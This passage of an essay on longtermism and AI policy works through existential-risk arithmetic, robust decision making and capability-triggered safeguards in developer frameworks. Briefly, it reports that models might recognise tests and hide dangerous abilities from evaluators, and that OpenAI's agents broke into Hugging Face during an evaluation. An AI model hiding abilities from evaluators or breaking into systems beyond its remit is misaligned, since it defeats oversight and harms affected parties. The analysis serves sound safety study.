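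Counting future people can also change which catastrophe to prevent first. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only present people count, the war that kills everyone is about 1% worse. If future people also count, and the survivors would have had 100 trillion descendants, it is about 12,000 times as bad. Suppose an engineered disease has a 4% chance of killing half of humanity, and AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If both risks cost the same to reduce, a government that counts only present people should start with the disease, while a longtermist should start with AI.

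The two outlooks differ most over delay, and concern for present people is not always a reason for caution. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people have 40 years left on average and safe superintelligence would give them 400, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 90%. In his more detailed models, accepting a high risk is also often better, and under many assumptions the best plan is to move fast and then pause briefly. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept even more.

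About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.7% of the people now alive. If safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would benefit people now alive only if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If 100 trillion future lives are also counted, a reduction of less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point would be enough, provided other dangers did not build up during the delay.

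Bostrom stresses that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out other important factors and sets aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, objects partly because an AI catastrophe may kill him before he is 65, so he and Bostrom also disagree about what is good for people alive now.

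Lundgren and Kudlek could reply that these cases illustrate their main worry, that strong longtermism permits or even requires harming present people. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a measure that killed a million people but lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million lives in expectation. A longtermist can reject such a measure by accepting moral limits on harming people for the greater good. She would then hold a weaker view than strong longtermism, as Lundgren and Kudlek want, but she could still decide how to spend her own money based on its effects on the far future.

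### Why a high risk makes the future worth less

All these comparisons depend on the figure of 100 trillion. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who believe humanity is in great danger are not entitled to assume such a long future.

Suppose each century of human life has value *v*, and that in every century there is the same chance *r* that humanity dies out before the century's value is realised. Let *W* be the expected value of the whole future. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* and then faces the same prospects again, so

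*W* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *W*), which gives *W* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Survival is therefore worth *v* + *W*, or *v*/*r*. If someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone, the chance of survival rises by *fr*. The gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out exactly, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less of a future to save.

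If *r* is 20%, survival is worth 5*v*. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, so the future is worth 4*v*. Halving this century's risk raises the chance to 90% and the value to 4.5*v*. If *r* is 2%, halving it raises the value from 49*v* to 49.5*v*. The gain in both cases is half a century's worth of human life.

If we compare equal cuts in percentage points, a high risk looks even worse for the longtermist case. Removing one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%. This is a reply to the objection that going from 20% to 10% is a much bigger achievement than going from 2% to 1%.

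Half a century of human life is still an enormous gain. Thorstad argues that reducing the risk need not be astronomically valuable, but he does not deny that it could be very valuable. With ten billion people in each century and a constant 20% risk, a cut of 0.1 points this century saves 50 million lives in expectation, about six times the 8 million saved if we count only present people. With the 100 trillion figure, the ratio was about 12,000. A longtermist this pessimistic therefore has priorities fairly close to those of someone who considers only the next few generations.

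Other assumptions can raise the gain. If a single act halved the risk in every future century, the future would be worth 9*v* instead of 4*v*, though it is hard to think of such an act. If value grew steadily, so that the tenth century was worth ten times the first, halving this century's risk would be worth 2.5*v*. If value grew with the cube of time, because people were settling space in all directions, halving this century's risk would be worth about 300*v*. But the settlers would have to start almost at once, since at 20% a century humanity has only about an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years.

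### The time of perils

Many people who think the risk is currently high expect it to fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations become able to destroy themselves before they learn to control their inventions, and that any that survive this "time of perils" are then fairly safe.

If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century, surviving this century is worth 10,000*v*. The future is worth 8,000*v*, and halving this century's risk raises that to 9,000*v*. This gain of 1,000*v* is 2,000 times the gain from the same act when the risk stayed at 20%. With ten billion people in each century, 10,000*v* is 100 trillion lives. So anyone who combines a 20% risk this century with Greaves and colleagues' figure is assuming that the risk will fall by roughly this much.

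The perils must also end soon. If they last *N* centuries, nearly all of a large gain comes from the term

*fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> × *V*,

where *V* is the value of the future once the perils are over. The middle factor is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and it shrinks quickly. Halving this century's 20% risk is worth:

| Later risk per century | Perils end after 1 century | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 |
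| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10*v* | 8*v* | 4.4*v* | 1.8*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 0.1% | 100*v* | 80*v* | 41*v* | 14*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 0.01% | 1,000*v* | 800*v* | 410*v* | 135*v* | 0.5*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend. She should do a great deal to survive it. If the danger lasted all year, though, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and would do better to enjoy the time she had.

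### Would the risk really fall that far?

A fall from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total risk over the next century at one in six, and the risk from natural causes alone at about 0.01%. So humanity would have to remove practically every danger of its own making and keep those dangers away for an average of a million years.

Sagan hoped that people would become wiser, and Ord thinks humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither says much about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so sharply. He points out that a united world would have only about 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk as a country with 5% of the world's population, because it would have 20 times as many people to protect. This argument underrates unity, because a single government could enforce a ban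 that separate countries would each be tempted to break. But we have little reason to expect such a government soon, and it might bring dangers of its own.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an economics researcher, argued that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a safety industry. If the two effects are equally strong, and consumption grows tenfold while safety grows a hundredfold, risk falls to a tenth of its original level. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that the dangers people worry about most come from new technology rather than from consumption. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, while in practice each country would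 prefer to let others pay.

Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but removing every natural risk would lower Ord's estimate of total risk only from 16.67% to 16.66%. Engineered diseases and hostile AI systems could probably travel to Mars as easily as people could. Settlements many light years away might offer real protection, but only after thousands of years, and protection that late would be worth little, as the last column of the table shows.

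### Safe AI as the way out

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) judged the arguments that do not appeal to AI too weak, and in a later paper he set the AI argument aside as too complicated to address there. The case that reducing AI risk has astronomical value may therefore depend on what safe AI would do for humanity afterwards.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that some risks, such as nuclear war, build up for as long as humanity is exposed to them, while the risk from superintelligence comes mostly when people first build it. If that goes well, the system will not itself be a danger and will be powerful enough to eliminate the other risks. It could deflect asteroids and, presumably, detect a new disease before it spread.

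McAleese says that this follows from the definition of a safe superintelligence, but we can't learn from a definition how people would use such a system. A company might own it and use it to make money, or several countries might each have one and threaten one another. The same technology would speed up the invention of new weapons. To stop everyone from ever building such a weapon, somebody would need lasting control over the whole world, which is the kind of lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues think AI could make possible. Such a world government might be a disaster even if it kept humanity alive.

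These are good reasons to doubt that the risk would fall to 0.01%, but a longtermist doesn't have to be confident that it would. If she gives it a 1% chance, and otherwise expects a constant 20%, halving this century's risk is worth about 10*v*. It is worth less than a single century's value only if she puts the chance under 0.05%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. Thorstad has shown that the arguments for a sharp fall are weak, but that isn't enough to justify a probability under 0.05%. Most of the value then comes from an unlikely possibility, as in Tarsney's models, and the longtermist must also assume that a long future would be good.

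If safe AI would end the other dangers, delaying it prolongs them. Ord puts the risk from AI over the next century at one in ten, and his total estimate leaves about 7% for everything else, or about 0.07 percentage points a year if spread evenly. A longtermist who accepts these figures should want a year's delay only if it lowers AI risk by more than that. This threshold is far above the ten-thousandth of a percentage point that seemed sufficient when other risks did not accumulate during the delay, but it is about a tenth of what someone concerned only with present people would require.

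### Which AI policies need the longer claim

Governments have enough reason to fund AI safety research, independent tests of new models and investigations of incidents without considering anyone born after 2100. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, $10 billion of such work is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000, counting only the benefits to Americans alive today. Someone can still reject the work because they think AI is almost certainly harmless or that the work would achieve nothing, but neither objection depends on the far future.

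A pause in developing more capable systems is harder to judge because it has greater drawbacks, including a delay in any lives AI would save. McAleese guessed in 2022 that each year of safety research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. If he was right, a year's pause is worthwhile for present people as well as for future ones. If the true figure is 0.3 points, only someone who gives weight to later generations should want to wait. The answer also depends on how soon AI would save lives. If it would prevent a tenth of deaths in its early years, rather than all of them, a reduction of 0.07 points would make the pause worthwhile for present people too.

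Other policies make sense only if the distant future matters a lot. Shulman and Thornley mention paying researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small risks, and building sealed colonies whose residents would restart civilisation after a disaster. If the chance of needing a colony was 1%, one that housed 1,000 people would save ten lives in expectation, so nobody would build it for the sake of its residents. It might also be little use against a hostile AI system that could find it. Delaying AI for decades to remove the last fraction of a percent of risk would need the same justification, and so would putting the prevention of extinction ahead of preventing a likelier disaster that most people would survive.

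Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could keep up a policy that imposed such costs on its voters for small reductions in risk. They want longtermists to argue in politics for any policy that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and to persuade people to pay voluntarily for extras such as refuges. They claim this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a fully longtermist policy. That may be true if the cheapest measures remove most of the risk, but it is probably false if making advanced AI safe requires a long, expensive delay.

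## How to assess and plan for AI risk without reliable long-range forecasts

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test requires an estimate of how much a safety measure would lower the risk, and nobody has the data to make a good one. A government can instead look for a policy that does acceptably well across the whole range of estimates that informed people defend.

### Searching for the futures in which a policy fails

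Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe a way of doing this called robust decision making. (This Popper is Steven, a RAND researcher, not the philosopher Karl.) They developed it for deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how much each outcome matters. It goes roughly like this:

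1. List the actions available now, the uncertainties nobody controls and the standards people will use to judge the results. Build a computer model that connects them.
2. Run each option through a large set of futures, from hundreds to millions.
3. Take the most promising option and search for futures in which it does badly.
4. Revise the option and search again.
5. When revisions stop helping, describe the futures in which the option still fails, so that policymakers know what they are betting on.

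To compare options, Lempert and colleagues use regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best available option would have done in that same future. For option *j* in future *f*,

regret(*j*, *f*) = max<sub>*k*</sub> performance(*k*, *f*) − performance(*j*, *f*),

where *k* runs through all the options. A robust option has small regret in a wide range of futures, and for people with different values.

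Lempert and colleagues tried the method on the conflict between economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. Every fixed policy failed in some futures. Policies that set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted each year to meet them did better, but a computer search turned up futures in which meeting the milestones cost too much. The final policy relaxes the effort when costs pass a limit, and it did well on four measures of success. Other colleagues then invented surprises to test it further. Lempert's team did not recommend the policy to any government, because their model was too simple.

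### Three options and two futures

An invented example with only two futures can be worked by hand. Suppose a government must choose between leaving AI development unrestricted, halting it, and allowing it in stages, with extra safeguards when tests reveal certain abilities. AI may prove manageable or dangerous. The payoffs are in arbitrary units:

| Option | AI is manageable | AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
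| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted development | 10 | −100 | 90 |
| Staged development | 7 | −20 | 10 |
| Halt | −5 | −10 | 15 |

If AI is manageable, the best option scores 10, so staging has a regret of 3 and a halt has a regret of 15. If AI is dangerous, the best option scores −10, so unrestricted development has a regret of 90 and staging has a regret of 10. Staging therefore has the smallest worst-case regret. The statistician L. J. Savage proposed choosing on that basis, but Lempert and colleagues warn that his rule can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters. They suggest asking how much the probabilities would have to change to reverse the conclusion.

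If *p* is the chance that AI is dangerous, the expected values are 10 − 110*p* for unrestricted development, 7 − 27*p* for staging and −5 − 5*p* for a halt. Staging beats unrestricted development when *p* is above 3/83, or about 3.6%, and beats a halt when *p* is below 12/22, or about 55%. An official who puts *p* at 5% and another who puts it at 40% can therefore agree on staging.

An official who puts the danger at 2% should slightly prefer unrestricted development, which by her estimate is 1.3 units better in expectation than staging. But if the true chance is 12%, unrestricted development is about 7 units worse for the country in expectation than staging, so she might reasonably accept staging as a compromise.

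### How other payoffs change the answer

All this depends on the payoffs, which are as open to dispute as the probabilities. With different ones, staging is the best option over a different range:

| Change to the example | Staging is best when the chance of danger is |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.6% to 55% |
| Staging is costlier, and scores 2 if AI is manageable | 9% to 41% |
| Every loss in the dangerous future is 100 times as large | 0.04% to 1.2% |
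| Tests miss the danger in half of the dangerous futures | 7% to 19% |
| Tests miss it in four-fifths of them | never |

In the last two rows, staging loses 100 whenever the tests miss the danger, just as unrestricted development does.

Counting future generations could multiply the losses by 100 or more. The officials at 5% and 40% would then still agree with each other, but they would both choose a halt. So a rough estimate of the risk is enough only if people already roughly agree on what they stand to lose. They must also agree on what a halt would achieve, because its score of −10 in the dangerous future assumes that other countries stop too.

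### What AI policy has borrowed so far

Analysts in other fields use robust decision making. Mangin and colleagues applied it in 2025 to British state support for nuclear power, in a study that *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites. AI policy analysts have hardly used it. A 2026 proposal on LessWrong, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, recommends building a model that generates tens of thousands of AI futures, so that think tanks can find where their plans fail. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

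Several recent works have the same aim but don't use computation. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends rules that would work across several plausible paths of AI progress to 2030, and says different kinds of risk should be treated separately. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early, scale up their response and change it quickly. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping its later options open. These principles are sensible, but a government can't use them to tell whether a particular policy would fail.

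Other RAND researchers have studied a single future in more detail. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and specialists, who had to respond to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Exercises like this are good for finding gaps in a response, but researchers would need to test a policy in many different scenarios to find out whether it is robust.

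### Safeguards that wait for a measurement

Staged development relies on conditional plans, in which a developer or government decides in advance what it will do if a test gives a certain result. These plans don't require a forecast of when AI will become dangerous, but they do require enough warning to act.

Suppose a system becomes dangerous once it can do hacking jobs that would take an expert 160 hours, and the length of job that systems can do doubles every four months. The developer tests every three months and starts installing a safeguard when a test shows that the system has reached a set job length, the trigger. Installation takes six months, so the safeguard might not be ready until nine months after the system reaches the trigger. In that time, the length of job it can do grows by a factor of 2<sup>9/4</sup>, or about 4.8, so the trigger must be no higher than about 34 hours.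 If the doubling time falls to two months, the trigger must come down to about 7 hours.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has triggers of this sort. In its 2025 version, a model with "High" ability in an area such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 1 September, in "Path to Astra", it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities, and two days later OpenAI began releasing a more restricted version to selected customers. The step from High to Critical took less than seven months, so the developer in the example, who needs nine months, would have been too late.

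Anthropic previously made a stronger commitment, to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards, but dropped it in February 2026 in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Nathan Calvin, who includes the change in a list of criticisms of the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of sacrifices it had made for safety, such as delaying a model. Both lists can be accurate. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, but a promise to pause only with a significant lead gives the public little protection in a close race, when protection would matter most.

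The policy still has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations for future models, not observations of current ones. In August it had put the acceleration below a factor of two, though METR calculated 1.97 from the company's unpublished figures.

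It makes sense to act on expectations, because by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmarks, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders then have to trust a forecast. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others develop AI faster.

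Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. At that point, it plans to record and monitor critical development work, improve security and test its models' alignment systematically. Even so, Amodei announced on 30 November that training of the next model would start in January instead of November, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

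This is better evidence of caution than a promise, because the company lost time by doing it. But nobody can plan around a pause that depends on one company's judgement. Amodei has proposed a law that would require developers to assess risks before training new frontier models and allow regulators to block training or release. That would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing alone, at least among companies in the same country.

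### Danger that tests do not reveal

A trigger is useless if the harm comes before the test result. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* acknowledges that its assessment is limited, partly because dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow and models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Testing can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation seven weeks before OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. Anthropic has also told investors that it has previously noticed a significant acceleration in its development only after it happened.

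Robust decision making deals with this failure by adding it to the set of futures and revising the plan. Suppose tests miss the danger in a quarter of the dangerous futures. Staging is then best when the chance of danger is between about 5% and 29%. The government might revise the plan by lowering the triggers, monitoring systems after release and requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly. Suppose these changes reduce the payoff to 5 if AI is manageable, but limit the loss to 50 when tests miss the danger. The revised plan is then better than the original when the chance of danger is above 14%, and better than a halt when it is below 36%.

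Savage's rule would give a different answer. Once the set includes a future with hidden danger, the largest regret is 90 for the original staged plan and 40 for the revised one, so the rule favours a halt, whose largest regret is still 15. It would favour a halt even if the chance of hidden danger were one in a billion, which is a good reason not to rely on the rule alone.

The objection therefore narrows the case for staging, and how much depends on how good the tests are. Someone who thinks the tests will miss the danger in more than about 78% of dangerous futures should reject the original staged plan altogether, and prefer a halt over unrestricted development whenever the chance of danger is above 14%. Evidence about the tests' reliability could change her mind. Researchers can collect it now, for example by training a model to hide an ability and checking whether evaluators who don't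 know about the ability find it.

### Futures missing from the list

A set of scenarios may omit the future that matters most. A larger computer model doesn't solve this, because people choose what goes into it. According to the LessWrong proposal, if several think tanks adopted the same model, their mistakes would also become more alike.

Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include doubtful futures rather than exclude them too early, because including an impossible future does less damage than leaving out one that happens. Anyone can remove an impossible future later if the decision turns out to depend on it. Policymakers can also plan for an effect whatever its cause, as the fuel planners could plan for losing their guards. For example, protecting an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, makes them harder to steal, whoever the thief is.

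If people permanently lose control of AI, they can't correct their plan afterwards, so some safeguards should stay in place even when no trigger has gone off. Planners can overlook a possible future, but so can forecasters, so this risk is not a reason to prefer forecasting.

### Precaution has costs too

Cremer and Kemp (2022), in *In Search of a Methodology to Study Existential Risk*, argue that people who study existential risk must account for the dangers of exceptional measures taken to prevent catastrophe. A later version, *Democratising Risk*, calls this "response risk" and rates it as currently high in the field. A government that enforced a worldwide halt might need to monitor every large computing centre, and could use the same powers against its opponents. Even a short delay can reduce a developer's lead. According to Mathur's report, leading American developers are often only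 a few months apart, and American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would shrink the American lead over China by between an eighth and a quarter if Chinese developers didn't slow down as well.

Analysts should test precautions as hard as they test the absence of precautions, which means counting these losses in the payoffs. The example does this when it gives staging 7 instead of 10. If a halt also carried a risk of tyranny that lowered its payoff by another 20 units in both futures, it would score −25 and −30, and staging would be better than a halt however likely each future is.

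Governments can also limit the cost of a policy in advance. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends a "safety valve" for climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cost from rising too high. For AI, a law could let a restriction lapse after two years unless independent testers found a reason to renew it. Lifting a restriction automatically when costs rose would be riskier for AI than for the climate, where one more year of emissions does limited harm. Pressure to lift an AI restriction may also be greatest when the systems are most capable.

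### How to report an estimate

To judge whether and how to use a risk estimate, planners need to know what outcome it covers, by what date, and how someone arrived at it. A report of a risk of "5% from AI" leaves out all three. In the tournament, the experts' median estimate was four times as high for catastrophe as for extinction.

A better report would state the outcome, the horizon, the method and a simple baseline, and give a range. It would also keep claims that someone will be able to check apart from those that nobody can. Here is an invented example:

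| | Checkable claim | Claim nobody can usefully check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | One AI incident causes over $1 billion of damage | AI causes human extinction |
| Horizon | End of 2028 | 2100 |
| Method | 40 forecasters, asked separately in December 2026 | The same 40, using a six-step argument |
| Baseline | 15%, from ten years without such an incident | None that fits |
| Middle half of answers | 20% to 45% | 0.2% to 6% |
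| What would count against it | Poor scores across many such questions | A flaw in one of the six steps |

The baseline comes from a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has not happened in *n* years, the rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that it will happen in the next *m*, which is 2/13 here. This figure is crude, but readers can compare the forecasts with it to see how much the forecasters' own judgement added. The range should also be labelled as a measure of disagreement between the forecasters, because all 40 could share the same mistake.

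The report should then compare each range with the probability at which the decision changes. If that threshold is 1%, the range of 0.2% to 6% includes values above and below it, which a median alone would not show.

Companies can report on safety work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal the company set in February, which was to build an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The company set a target date of 1 January 2027, described the comparison it would make, and reported success in October. Readers can tell what the company promised and when, but Anthropic judged the result itself and had expressed only "moderate confidence" in advance. If it had given a probability of success, such as 60%, and done the same for dozens of goals, anyone could eventually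 measure its calibration.

*Prognostic uncertainty and accountability, moral uncertainty and ‘value lock-in’*, a 2025 article on long-term governance, asks on what basis the public can hold policymakers responsible for effects they can hardly predict when they decide. Nobody will be able to blame an official in 2030 for a bad forecast about 2100, but people can ask whether she published her range and threshold, whether the tests took place on time, and whether she acted as she had said she would when a result crossed the threshold.
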